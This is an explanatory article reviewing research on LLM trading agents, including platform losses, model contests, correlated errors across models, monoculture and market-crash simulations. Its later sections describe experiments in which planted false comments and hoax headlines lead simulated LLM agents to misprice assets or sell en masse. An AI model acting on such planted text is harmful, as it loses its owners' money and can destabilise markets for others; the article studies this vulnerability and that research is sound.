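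These liquidation rates are probably too low. The simulated exchange closed positions about half as readily as the real one would, and it didn't charge for slippage or for holding a position overnight.

### How settings and screens steer the agents

The agents ignored volatility largely because their owners' settings determined leverage. Each step up on the risk slider raised leverage by 0.425 on average, and when owners specified a leverage figure in their written strategy, the agents followed it closely. Agents that combined a strategy of buying rising assets with the maximum trading-frequency setting accounted for 11% of positions and 62% of liquidations.

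Thinking about the risk of liquidation didn't help agents avoid it. In 45% of cases, an agent calculated before trading how far the price could move before liquidation. It then chose the same position size as other agents, but its positions were liquidated more often (5.8% of the time against 1.2%). Barton and colleagues think agents do this calculation when they are already planning an aggressive trade.

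The display also influenced which assets agents chose. DXAP listed nine: the day's top three gainers, top three losers and three most traded. Agents picked from this list 46.5% of the time, about five times as often as they would by chance. They might have done so because these assets were the most interesting, so the researchers compared the third-ranked gainer, which was on the list, with the fourth, which wasn't. The two should be almost equally attractive, but agents chose the listed one 1.75 times as often (uncertainty range 1.49 to 2.06).

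This method, regression discontinuity, usually isolates a cause well because little else changes at the cut-off. It's a bit less reliable with whole-number ranks than with a continuous score, since the third-biggest gainer has always risen at least slightly more than the fourth. Still, showing three names rather than four seems to have redirected a lot of trades. This also suggests that crowding can come from what agents are shown rather than how they reason. If thousands of agents see the same short list, they will tend to buy from it, whatever strategies their owners wrote.

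Tests before the launch of DX Terminal Pro found that prompt wording had similar effects. *Operating-Layer Controls* reports that when the sentence telling agents about the 2.3% fee was in the eighth paragraph of the prompt, agents mentioned fees in 3% of their reasoning. When the developers moved it to the first paragraph, the share rose to 74%. In the same version, they gave agents a rough minimum for how often to hold off trading at each activity level. The agents treated these numbers as targets, and those on the highest setting traded less than those on the middle one. When the developers replayed market situations with the token names swapped, agents chose tokens named after animals more often, but explained their choices by the market data.

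Owners who gave their agents concrete instructions, such as when to sell, finished in profit 4.2 times as often as those who asked their agents to outperform or pick winners. This comparison is observational, and people who write clear exit rules may be better investors in other ways.

The DX Research Group builds the software around the model, so it has a commercial interest in concluding that this software matters more than the model. But it published heavy losses on both of its platforms, and it lists three findings that it retracted, including two claims that a particular group of agents was profitable. Both platforms relied mostly on one family of models, so the results may not apply to other models.

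### Public contests

Alpha Arena, run by the startup Nof1, is the best-known contest between models from different companies. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* examines whether a language model can trade systematically "with minimal guidance". In the first season, six models each got $10,000 of real money to trade on Hyperliquid. According to magnusross's *Zero alpha*, each model received the market's state and its own position about every three minutes, then decided whether to buy, sell or hold any of six crypto assets.

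The season ended on November 3, 2025. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* gives the final balances:

| Model | Final balance | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | $12,231 | +22% |
| DeepSeek | $10,489 | +5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 | −42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 | −46% |
| Grok | $4,208 | −58% |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 | −59% |

Together, the models turned $60,000 into $42,298. With one account per model, the ranking could easily be luck.

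Nof1 later gave eight models $10,000 each in four separate two-week contests on US technology stocks. ThinkAdvisor reports that the models lost about a third of the money overall and that only 6 of the 32 results were profitable. The models also behaved very differently under identical instructions. In one contest, Grok 4.20 made 158 trades and Qwen made 1,418.

That was the contest in which models could see how their rivals were doing, and Grok's result there was the best of any. But one good result over two weeks can't show that this information changed how models trade. Although the models were ranked against each other, their real opponents were the other investors in the market. A $10,000 order hardly moves the price of a large technology stock, so one model's purchases did not make the same trade less profitable for the next.

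Some tests have gone better. *When Agents Trade* (2025) scored agents on live stock and cryptocurrency prices, and many did better than buying and holding the asset. One gained 8.6% on Tesla shares, and another gained 39.7% on the cryptocurrency ether in one configuration but lost money on bitcoin. No agent or model was consistently best across assets. When a test covers many combinations of agent, model and asset, some will do well by chance. The blogger Jim Moran compared 11 AI trading contests and found that every one had at least one profitable model, but the median model made money in only two.

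### Did these agents have an edge to lose?

AI trading agents probably haven't been profitable, at least on the DX platforms. The second fleet's paper trades up to late July lost $217,000 at a standard fee, and would have lost $148,000 with no fees. Competition among the agents couldn't explain these losses, because paper trades don't move the real prices that the agents trade at.

If some agents had been skilled, those that did well in one period should have tended to do well in the next. Barton and colleagues found almost no relationship, with a rank correlation of 0.018, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the ranking stayed the same. The agents often bought just after a price had jumped. Those assets had gained 1.4% on average in the four hours before the purchase but showed no clear gain in the four hours after. Agents in the first fleet also did this, with no better results.

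Within a day, 43% of the second fleet's positions were up at least 3% at some point, but about half of these ended in a loss. Volatile prices often move 3% in both directions, so these gains don't prove that the agents picked well. An automatic rule that sold after a 2% fall or a 4% rise would have improved the average result by 0.39% per position, but none of the 16 exit rules tested would have made the fleet reliably profitable.

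A stronger model might not have helped either. In June 2026 the researchers gave three leading models the same 416 recorded market situations. Each model's choices fell about 2.6% short of the best available result, and the shortfalls differed by only about 0.01 percentage points, although the test cost $204 to run with one model and $8 with another. The test replayed old situations, which is not the same as trading, and newer models have come out since.

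We can learn little from these losses about how fast an edge fades as rivals arrive. To measure that, a researcher would need to start with agents that make money when few others are trading, then add competitors and track the agents' profits. Neither DX platform was set up this way. In DX Terminal Pro, the agents did move prices against one another, and an agent that joined the FEET rush late paid more because others had bought first, but there was no smaller version of the market to compare it with.

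The public evidence could also leave out successful agents. Moran points out that contest agents lack the private research and fast execution of a hedge fund, and would probably do better inside one. Jay Azhang, Nof1's founder, thinks that "LLMs can't really make money by themselves" and need sophisticated software and data around them, which Nof1 sells. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, wrote that none of the trading bots he follows has shown a lasting edge. He expects the first people to build a bot that has one to keep quiet, because they will make more from trading with it than from publicity.

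## Why do AI agents from different companies make the same choices?

The agents that rushed to buy FEET all ran the same model. Whether agents from a dozen companies would have done the same depends on how similar those companies' models are. The danger is correlated error, in which several agents make a mistake in the same direction on the same occasion. Agreement alone isn't a problem, because two agents that notice the same bargain should both buy it.

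### How shared errors limit a group

Suppose N agents each estimate what an asset is worth, and a manager averages their estimates. If the agents' errors are independent, they mostly cancel, because some agents guess too high and others too low. Let σ² be the variance of one agent's error, which measures how widely it varies. Let ρ be the correlation between two agents' errors, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always move together.

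When the manager adds up all N errors, each agent contributes σ² to the variance of the sum, and each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs of agents contributes ρσ². Dividing the sum by N to get an average divides its variance by N², which gives:

variance of the average error = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

Adding agents shrinks (1 − ρ)σ²/N towards zero but does not change ρσ², which is the risk floor. If σ² is 100 and ρ is 0.4, the variance is 6 + 40 = 46 with ten agents and 40.06 with a thousand. With a thousand independent agents, it would be 0.1.

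The effective number of agents turns this into a head count, by asking how many independent agents would do equally well. That many agents would have a variance of σ²/N_eff, and setting this equal to the formula above gives:

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

If ρ is above zero, N_eff can never exceed 1/ρ, however many agents join.

### Where the figure of 1.4 forecasters comes from

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026), a security review of 15 published designs for trading agents, mentions that ten language-model forecasters are worth about 1.4 independent ones. The formula gives that answer when ρ is 0.68, since 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.68) = 1.40. At the same ρ, a thousand forecasters would still be worth less than 1.5. The ten forecasters did not come from ten different companies, which makes the result less alarming.

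Wang and Saxena took the figure from *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026). Its ten forecasters were copies of one small model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, betting in a simulated prediction market. They bet on questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, rather than on future events, and each question offered one right and one wrong answer. The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70. The 0.68 is an average over four models, each compared with itself in separate runs without a market, so the copies can't have been following one another's bets.

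Begin and colleagues also write that the ten-copy market did worse than a single copy, with 67.6% of answers right against 70.2%. The margin of error on the market's score was over five points, so the two may be equally good. Accuracy stayed between 66% and 70% as the number of copies rose from 5 to 40, which is a clearer result.

Copies of a model make similar errors because they share its tendencies on each question. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) shows this with Fermi estimates, which are rough guesses at hard-to-look-up quantities. The errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.91. After the researchers subtracted the average error for each question and run, almost no correlation remained. Asking the same model repeatedly therefore averages out random variation but not the error its answers share.

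The relevant measure for agents from different companies is the correlation between different models. Begin and colleagues found a correlation of 0.40 across four model families (Llama, Qwen, Mistral and GLM), which makes ten agents equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. The Fermi study found 0.59 across 15 small models, but a few extreme questions inflate its correlations. Reducing the influence of those questions lowered the correlation between models' average errors from 0.83 to about 0.65.

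### Seven models and 64 trading scenarios

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) tested trading decisions directly. They gave seven models 64 scenarios that varied the gap between an asset's price and its true value, recent price trend, volatility and analysts' opinions. They averaged each model's five answers to each scenario.

Any competent trader buys more when an asset is cheaper, so the models would have agreed to some extent just by trading competently. To remove this source of agreement, the researchers fitted a straight line for each model relating its order to the gap between the asset's price and its value. Suppose the line predicts that a model will buy 10 units when the asset is $20 too cheap, and the model buys 13. The leftover 3 units might reflect a rising price or an optimistic analyst. The researchers then measured how closely the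 leftovers of each pair of models moved together.

Pairs of more capable models had more similar leftovers. This was true for capability measured by Chatbot Arena ratings, which come from people's votes on chatbot answers (p = 0.001), and by MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam (p < 0.001). Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. Dividing the risk floor (0.010) by the variance of a single model's leftover (0.021) gives a ρ of about 0.48, so even an unlimited number of such agents would be equivalent to only about 2.1 independent ones.

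The p-values are too low because the 21 pairs of models are not independent observations. Each of the seven models appears in six pairs. One of the models, Llama 3.2 3B, is far weaker than most of the others. If such a model trades erratically, all six of its pairs will combine low capability with low correlation, and the regression will treat them as six separate pieces of evidence. A fairer test would be to shuffle the capability scores among the seven models many times and count how often the shuffled scores produce a pattern as strong as the real one.

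The result about companies is weaker still. The paper describes a panel of seven models but lists eight, two each from Meta, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Any seven of those eight include only three pairs from the same company. A test with three pairs could easily miss a real effect, so this panel can't support Ross and colleagues' claim that using more providers fails to address the main cause of correlated failures. Most of the models are also small and cheap, although the paper calls them frontier models.

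A leftover isn't necessarily a mistake, either. The scenarios also varied trends, volatility and analysts' opinions, but the straight line removed only the response to the gap. Two models that both sensibly trade less in a volatile market will therefore have similar leftovers. Weaker models may also answer less consistently, and random variation lowers any measured correlation. Either effect could make capable models look more alike even if they don't share more errors.

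### Larger tests

Much larger datasets support the link with capability, but their evidence on companies is mixed. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 349 models on about 12,000 exam questions from one public leaderboard and 71 models on about 14,000 from another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second. If they had chosen among the wrong answers at random, they would have matched 13% and 33% of the time.

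Some of that excess comes from the questions rather than the models, because a question may have one tempting wrong answer that people would pick too. An error in the answer key would also make the best models seem to share a mistake when they are right. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a better baseline. For each question, it estimates from other models how often two wrong answers match.

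In all of Kim and colleagues' data, which also included ratings of how well résumés fit job descriptions, more accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers. Models from the same company also agreed more often, by 6.6 percentage points on the larger leaderboard and 2.2 on the smaller one. The company effect was not significant in the résumé data, which covered only 20 models. These estimates also treat overlapping pairs of models as separate observations, but data on hundreds of models are a much firmer basis than data on seven.

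Accurate models agree often simply because they are often right, so a fair comparison has to allow for that. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use the measure

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Take questions with ten options. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on about 81% of questions, and two that are right half the time will agree on about 28%. If the strong pair actually agrees on 87% and the weak pair on 50%, both have a similarity of about 0.31. (The full measure also uses the probability that each model gives to every option.)

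Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models by accuracy and compared each with models of similar accuracy from other developers. Similarity between models rose strongly with accuracy. It was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend. But their estimate of chance agreement assumes that wrong answers are spread evenly over the wrong options, so tempting wrong answers may still explain part of the trend.

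*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) had models judge which of two answers was better. Errors by leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between Google's Gemini models. This supports Ross and colleagues' view that which company made a model matters little, at least among leading models.

The forecasting task in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) comes closest to what a trader does. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave probabilities for 568 real events, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. However, Spiro defines error as the forecast minus the outcome, which makes bad luck look like a shared mistake. If three forecasters all correctly give a coin a 50% chance of landing heads, their errors are identical on every toss, so they have a correlation of 1.

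The table puts these results on one scale. The last column is 1/ρ, the most that any number of such agents could be worth.

| Test | ρ | Effective number | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Begin and colleagues: ten copies of one model | 0.68 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Begin and colleagues: ten agents from different families | 0.40 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| *Shared Item-Level Error*: 30 answers from different models | 0.59 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
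| Ross and colleagues: seven traders | 0.48 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence*: six leading models as judges | 0.44 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| Spiro: three forecasters | 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

The tasks differ too much for a ranking, and shared difficulty or luck raises several of these correlations. The effective number can also make a group look safer than it is, because it depends on the average correlation. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), 15 leading models all failed the same 16 of 480 questions. A standard statistical model fitted to their average correlation predicted far fewer shared failures, even when the researchers kept only one model per company. The size of the gap is uncertain because there were so few cases.

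### What could make the models alike

Some models with different names may share parts. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both missed, though the researchers knew of no public link between the two models.

Researchers most often attribute these matching choices to shared training data, since every large developer trains on much of the same public text. Spiro found that the models' biases across five subject areas had a correlation of 0.87 with those of human forecasters from before ChatGPT's launch. The models may have learned these biases from what people wrote. But five subject areas is a very small sample, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance.

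Similar tuning has better experimental support. After a model has learned from text, developers usually train it further to give answers that people or other models rate highly. Begin and colleagues compared models before and after this step. The correlation between copies rose from 0.56 to 0.80 for a small model and from 0.47 to 0.75 for a larger one.

This doesn't show that tuning makes one company's model more like another's. Preference tuning can make a model less random, so it gives its most common answer more often. Copies of that model would then agree more with each other, even if their most common answers moved further from those of other models. Goel and colleagues' data are more relevant here because they cover models from different developers. Among instruction-tuned models, similarity rose faster with capability. This finding is observational, but it is consistent with companies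 tuning their models towards similar answers.

Agents may also act alike because they read the same news. All 15 designs in Wang and Saxena's review use price history, 14 use news, and 12 run on models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family. Amateurs who build their own agents tend to use the same few free data sources. The exam studies can't measure how much this matters, because they gave every model the same questions. Measuring it would require an experiment that gives some agents different news and compares how often they make mistakes together.

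Shared settings can also lead agents to make the same choices. In Ross and colleagues' market simulations, agents started with identical portfolios, so they reached their cash limits at similar times whichever model they ran. Temperature is a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. When Begin and colleagues raised it from 0.3 to 1.0, the correlation between copies fell from 0.85 to 0.54. The short list of assets on the DXAP platform also steered agents toward similar choices.

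Ross and colleagues separate some of these influences by splitting each agent's leftover error into a part common to all agents, a part common to its model family and a part of its own. Applying this split to Begin and colleagues' averages suggests that roughly 0.40 of the variance is common to all families, 0.28 is common to copies of the same model, and 0.32 belongs to the individual run. By this estimate, more of the shared error is common to models from different companies than is limited to copies of one model. TruthfulQA probably exaggerates the part common to all families, because its questions target misconceptions that appear throughout the text these companies train on.

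### Where model families still differ

A correlation of 0.40 still allows considerable disagreement, as the very different trading rates in Nof1's contests suggest. In Ross and colleagues' market simulations, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite traded about 30% more than Claude Sonnet 4.6 for each dollar of mispricing.

*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) scored models on 62 tasks and found that eight had nearly the same pattern of deviations, with an average correlation of 0.90. Claude and Gemini had a correlation of only 0.12 with each other and less than 0.20 with the other eight. They were also the two best performers, which seems to conflict with the idea that better models always become more alike. But if the best models rarely deviate, small random differences could account for much of the low correlation.

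Models that differ in capability also tend to make less correlated errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, the errors of leading models had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of open-weight models, which anyone can download. Mixing the two groups added independent evidence but didn't always make the majority vote more accurate, because the weaker models made more errors of their own.

### How a better shared model can lower the total

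Monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same model or on models that behave alike. It can leave the group worse off even when everyone has switched to a more accurate model. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved this in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* for two firms that each hire one person. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use an algorithm that gives every user the same, more accurate ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest candidate on its list who is still available.

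In a small example of the effect, there are three candidates and only one is good. A firm's own staff rank the good candidate first 50% of the time, second 25% and last 25%. The algorithm is more accurate, ranking the good candidate first 60% of the time, second 20% and last 20%.

If both firms use the algorithm, they get the same ranking and hire the top two candidates on it. One of those two is the good candidate 80% of the time. If both firms use their own staff, the firm that goes first hires the good candidate 50% of the time. When it doesn't, it has hired one of the bad candidates, and the second firm's independent ranking puts the good candidate above the remaining bad one 62.5% of the time. The chance that one of the firms hires the good candidate is therefore 50% + 50% × 62.5% = 81.25%, slightly higher than with the algorithm.

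Yet neither firm wants to give up the algorithm. The table gives a firm's chance of hiring the good candidate:

| | Rival uses its own staff | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own staff | 40.6% | 37.5% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 47.5% | 40.0% |

The algorithm is the better choice for each firm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it. Each ends up with 40% when it could have had 40.6%. The pair would do best if one firm used the algorithm and the other used its staff. That arrangement finds the good candidate 85% of the time.

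Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem needs two conditions. When two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top name on a list must be better on average than the second name. A firm must also do better choosing after a less accurate rival than after a more accurate one. Under these conditions, for any level of human accuracy, there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms will adopt even though it leaves them jointly worse off. The conditions hold in several standard models of ranking errors but fail in others. In one common model, sharing a ranking does no harm.

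The losses in their examples are small. In one case with three candidates, the firms lose about 4%, and in a case with three firms, each earns 0.551 when it could have earned 0.552. The harm also disappears if the algorithm is good enough, which in the example above means putting the good candidate in the top two more than 81.25% of the time. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) proves that the firms together get at least half of the best possible total if no hire has negative value and each ranking is at least as likely to order two candidates correctly as to reverse them.

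Kim and colleagues tested these ideas in a simulated job market where language models rated real résumés. Firms did worst at hiring the best applicants when they all used the same model, and did best when each used a recent model from one of several companies. The recent models' errors were more alike than those of randomly selected models, but their greater accuracy outweighed this loss of diversity.

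This similarity can still hurt applicants. In a separate test, up to 20 firms each interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. If 20 firms had chosen at random, 0.3% of applicants would have received no interview. When the firms used different language models, about 20% received none, though some of those applicants may have been unsuited to the job.

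## Can AI agents that act alike destabilise a market?

When a trading agent misjudges a share, its order moves the price, whereas a hiring model's misjudgement leaves the applicant unchanged. Every other trading agent then sees the new price and may react to it, so a shared mistake can grow after the agents have made it. Two crashes that predate LLM agents show how this can happen.

### August 2007: many funds with the same shares

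Quantitative funds choose their investments with computer models. Many hold market-neutral long-short portfolios, which a general rise or fall in the market should hardly affect. In the week of August 6, 2007, several of these funds suffered unprecedented losses, even though the US market rose that Tuesday and Wednesday. Newspapers soon reported that some of the most consistently profitable funds had lost 5% to 30% for the month.

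Because the funds keep their holdings secret, *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) studied the episode through a simple strategy of the same kind. Each day it bought the shares that had done worse than average the day before and shorted those that had done better, betting that the differences would partly reverse. The strategy lost 1.16% on Tuesday, 2.83% on Wednesday and 2.86% on Thursday. On Friday it gained 5.92%, recovering most of the loss.

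The real funds lost more because they used leverage, and they probably used so much of it because their edge had shrunk. Before trading costs, the simple strategy earned 1.38% a day in 1995, 0.57% in 1998 and 0.15% in 2006, as more money went into similar strategies. Khandani and Lo calculate that a fund whose positions were worth twice its capital in 1998 would have needed positions worth nearly eight times its capital to earn the same return in 2006. With that much leverage, the strategy would have lost over a quarter of its money in three days.

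Leverage also forces funds to sell. A fund with $100 of capital and $800 of positions would have lost about $16 by Wednesday evening. Its positions, still roughly $800, would then be 9.5 times its remaining $84 of capital. To get back to eight times, it would have to close $128 of positions, or eight times its loss. Closing them means selling the shares it owns and buying back the ones it shorted. Both push prices against other funds with similar holdings, which then lose money and have to close positions too.

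Khandani and Lo think the first seller was a large fund or a bank's trading desk that had lost money on credit investments and raised cash by selling what was easiest to sell. Friday's rebound supports this account, because bad news about the companies would have lowered prices for longer. A fund with positions worth eight times its capital would have lost only about 2% to 6% if it kept them through the week, depending on how it rebalanced, but selling them on Thursday evening would have made a loss of a quarter of its capital permanent.

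The funds could end up with the same shares without copying one another because they searched the same historical data and found the same patterns, and many used the same commercial risk software. Shared data and tools are also among the likely reasons LLM agents from different companies make similar choices.

Khandani and Lo call their account tentative because they did not have any fund's records. In a follow-up that used transaction data, Khandani and Lo (2011) dated a short burst of selling to August 1 and a longer one to the morning of August 6. They also concluded that traders who normally stand ready to buy and sell had withdrawn money starting on August 8. A comparison with August 1998 supports the idea that crowding and leverage caused the losses. Other funds were also selling in a hurry then, as the hedge fund LTCM was collapsing, but the simple strategy showed no comparable losses.

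### The Flash Crash: one large seller and few buyers

On May 6, 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered in little more than half an hour. The Dow Jones index fell nearly 1,000 points, briefly erasing $1 trillion in market value (CNNMoney, 2010).

Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash* (2017), quote two US regulators' official account of the crash. A mutual fund company set out to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 index, worth about $4.1 billion. It used a program that aimed to sell contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The program sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes.

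The rule failed because trading volume is a poor guide to how much a market can absorb. High-frequency traders bought some of the contracts and then resold them to one another. In one 14-second stretch they traded over 27,000 contracts, about 49% of all trading, but added only about 200 to their holdings, according to the official findings quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The program responded to the extra volume by selling more.

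Kirilenko and colleagues had records of every trade in this futures contract, covering more than 15,000 accounts, and classed 16 of those accounts as high-frequency traders. Together, the 16 never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and slower market makers never held more than 1,500, so neither group could take on much of a 75,000-contract sale. Just before the exchange paused trading for five seconds, buy orders had fallen to less than 1% of the morning's level. The contract's price steadied after the pause, but some individual shares kept falling, and more than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% above or below those of a few minutes earlier.

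The high-frequency traders followed the same trading pattern during the crash as in the three days before it. They did sell about 2,000 contracts shortly before the pause, but the crash didn't require them to change their usual behavior. (How much the sell program contributed is disputed. The data company Nanex argues that none of its orders demanded immediate execution, while a later study found that half of them did.)

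In 2007, fund managers had similar holdings and reduced them at the same time, whereas in 2010 a single program with a badly chosen rule started most of the trouble. In both cases there were too few buyers for the amount on sale. A simulation of AI traders therefore needs assumptions about buyers as well as sellers, and those assumptions can determine the result.

### LLM traders with good and bad information

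Ross and colleagues followed their 64 trading scenarios with a simulated market. One asset trades for 100 rounds. Its true value starts at $100, jumps to $120 in round 33 and drops to $90 in round 66. Noise traders trade alongside LLM agents, which see recent prices, their own cash and holdings, and an imprecise estimate of the true value. After each round, the price moves by

δ × (units bought − units sold) / N,

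where N is the number of traders and δ sets how strongly their orders move the price. Because of the division by N, a larger crowd doesn't push the price harder. The experiment therefore tests what happens when LLM agents replace noise traders, and not what happens when more agents arrive.

Replacing noise traders with LLM agents made prices more accurate. For all three models tested, the average gap between price and true value fell steadily as the agents' share rose. When LLM agents were the only traders, the gap was about $1.33 with Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, $1.69 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and $2.10 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Models that traded more per dollar of mispricing closed more of the gap. Ross and colleagues ran each condition five times. Because the agents received a good estimate of the true value, the result shows that they can act on such an estimate but not whether they can produce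 one.

In the next experiment, every agent in every round also read eight false comments, all saying that the estimate was 25% to 30% too high and that agents should trade on a lower value. This time, pricing errors grew as LLM agents replaced the other traders. When only LLM agents were left, the average error was five to seven times what noise traders alone produced. Eight comments of ordinary, mixed market talk did not have this effect, and every order pushed the price toward the true value. With the false comments, only 68% of Gemini's orders, 54% of Haiku's and 42% of Sonnet's did so.

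Sonnet has the highest benchmark scores of the three models, but its result is only weak evidence that better models are easier to mislead. The experiment tested just three models, with three runs per condition, and the comments told agents what to do, so a model that follows instructions closely would get the same result. An agent that fully believed the comments would value a $120 asset at $96 or less. If every agent did so, the price would move towards that level and stay there, causing a lasting mispricing rather than a sudden crash.

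In the all-LLM market, nobody could make money by ignoring the comments and buying the asset when the agents had underpriced it. Real markets have investors who look for such opportunities. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that they simulate one asset with a preset value and simplified trading, and that real traders could adapt in ways that make the effect larger or smaller. They also argue that mixing models wouldn't help, because agents that read the same text would make the same mistake. This follows from their formula for the risk floor, but they didn't test it, since each run used only one LLM.

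### Markets in which LLM traders hold out too long

LLM agents do worse when nobody tells them what the asset is worth. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) repeated a 1962 experiment by the economist Vernon Smith with LLM agents in place of people. Eleven buyers each had a private maximum price, and eleven sellers each had a private minimum, all between $0.75 and $3.25. In theory, six trades should take place at $2.00, although no trader knows that. The traders took turns in random order to make or accept an offer in a double auction, the format most stock exchanges use.

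Smith's human traders were trading close to $2.00 within five rounds. The table shows how widely trade prices were spread around $2.00, as a percentage of that price, and what share of the possible gains from trading the agents achieved. The LLM figures are averages over ten runs.

| Traders | Price spread, round 1 | Price spread, round 5 | Share of possible gain, round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (Smith's experiment) | 11.8% | 3.5% | not given |
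| GPT-5.4 mini | 27.6% | 11.7% | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 15.6% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 28.1% | 72% |

Most agents improved on the previous offer by a single cent and waited for someone else to give in. GPT-5.4 agents held out the longest and rarely traded until the buying and selling prices had almost met. In their worst round, they completed an average of 2.2 trades and achieved 36% of the possible gain, or about $2.70 out of $7.50.

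Each round ended after 300 turns, so patient agents might have traded more with extra time. The human figures come from a single session, although decades of later experiments with people also found that prices converge. Struski and colleagues didn't design the experiment to compare model sizes, so they warn against concluding that small models trade better.

These results don't contradict those of Ross and colleagues, whose agents have an estimate of the value and can always trade with a simulated dealer. In the double auction, agents have to discover the price and find a partner. No crash occurs in the double auction, but the results suggest how a crash could get worse. If LLM agents come to make up a large share of buyers and haggle over cents, a seller in a hurry may find few buyers near the fair price.

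### One false headline and 400 agents

Wang and Saxena studied sudden crashes. They first tested how three models, GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash, managed a holding of 300 shares. Each model saw 108 market situations three times. Half of the situations included an unsourced report that US regulators were investigating the company's accounts. DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time they saw this report, and Luna sold 77% of the time. In nearly every sale, the model sold all 300 shares.

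The models differed much more when they saw only prices. Luna never traded without a headline. DeepSeek often sold after a large fall if its holding was already losing money, and did so in 89% of cases when the price had dropped 6% in five minutes. Gemini often bought after a fall if it had just acquired its shares, but sometimes sold if they were losing money.

Wang and Saxena then simulated an hour of trading in a share worth $100, with up to 800 agents that buy and sell with the measured probabilities. Each agent decides once every 240 seconds, roughly how long one published trading agent takes to reach a decision. The agents decide at different moments within that period. Value traders take the other side, buying 80 shares a second for every dollar the price is below $100.

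With no agents in the market, the false report lowered the price by 0.1%. With 100 DeepSeek agents, it caused a flash crash, defined as a fall of at least 5%, in 2% of runs. With 200, it did so in 92% of runs. With 300 or more agents, it caused a crash in every run, whichever of the three models the agents used. The average fall with 400 agents was about 9.6%, and the price recovered within minutes as the value traders bought. The agents' own investors lost money because the agents had sold many of their shares near the bottom.

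The pace of selling explains most of this result. If agents sell S shares a second, the price stops falling once it is S/80 dollars too low, because the value traders are then buying as fast as the agents sell. In one comparison case, a program sells 120,000 shares over ten minutes, or 200 a second. The formula gives a fall of $2.50, and the simulated fall was 2.6%. The 400 agents hold the same number of shares in total, but the report reaches 14 out of every 15 of them, and those agents sell within about four minutes. That is around 470 shares a second, which gives a fall of about $5.80.

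The rest of the 9.6% probably comes from two other features of the simulation. Orders for whole holdings arrive in uneven bursts, and each share sold can move the price up to five times as much when the market is volatile. When Wang and Saxena switched off the volatility effect, 200 agents no longer caused any crashes after the report, though 400 still did every time. The timing of the agents' decisions also matters. When each agent had its own decision cycle of one to ten minutes, 400 agents crashed the market in only 13% of runs, but 600 did so in 97%.

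Agents can also make a crash worse without any false news. In another case, an outside seller sold 220,000 shares in five minutes, and the price fell 9.2% with no agents in the market. With DeepSeek agents, which tend to sell once they are losing money, it fell 17.3% with 400 agents and 23.7% with 800. With 400 Gemini agents it fell 10.8%. Luna agents did not react to the falling price and made no difference. The 17.3% figure depends on only nine answers per market situation, but resampling those answers kept it between about 16% and 18%.

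Wang and Saxena also replayed hoaxes that had moved real markets. One was a false press release that cost the company Emulex $2.2 billion in market value within 16 minutes in 2000, and all three models sold everything in response. Another was a 2013 message from the Associated Press's hacked Twitter account about explosions at the White House. When the message named Barack Obama, Gemini sold in only 28% of cases and usually recognized the old hoax. When "the President" replaced the name, Gemini sold in 96% of cases. Luna almost always held on to its shares and usually explained that the news needed confirmation. A market of Luna agents therefore did not crash in response to this hoax, while markets of 300 DeepSeek or Gemini agents crashed every time.

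Most of the simulations draw decisions from a table of measured answers. To test whether a live model would react differently to prices that its own sales had moved, Wang and Saxena had Luna make each decision live in the ten minutes after the headline. With 200 agents, the market crashed in nine of ten runs, just as it had with the table.

### How many real agents would it take?

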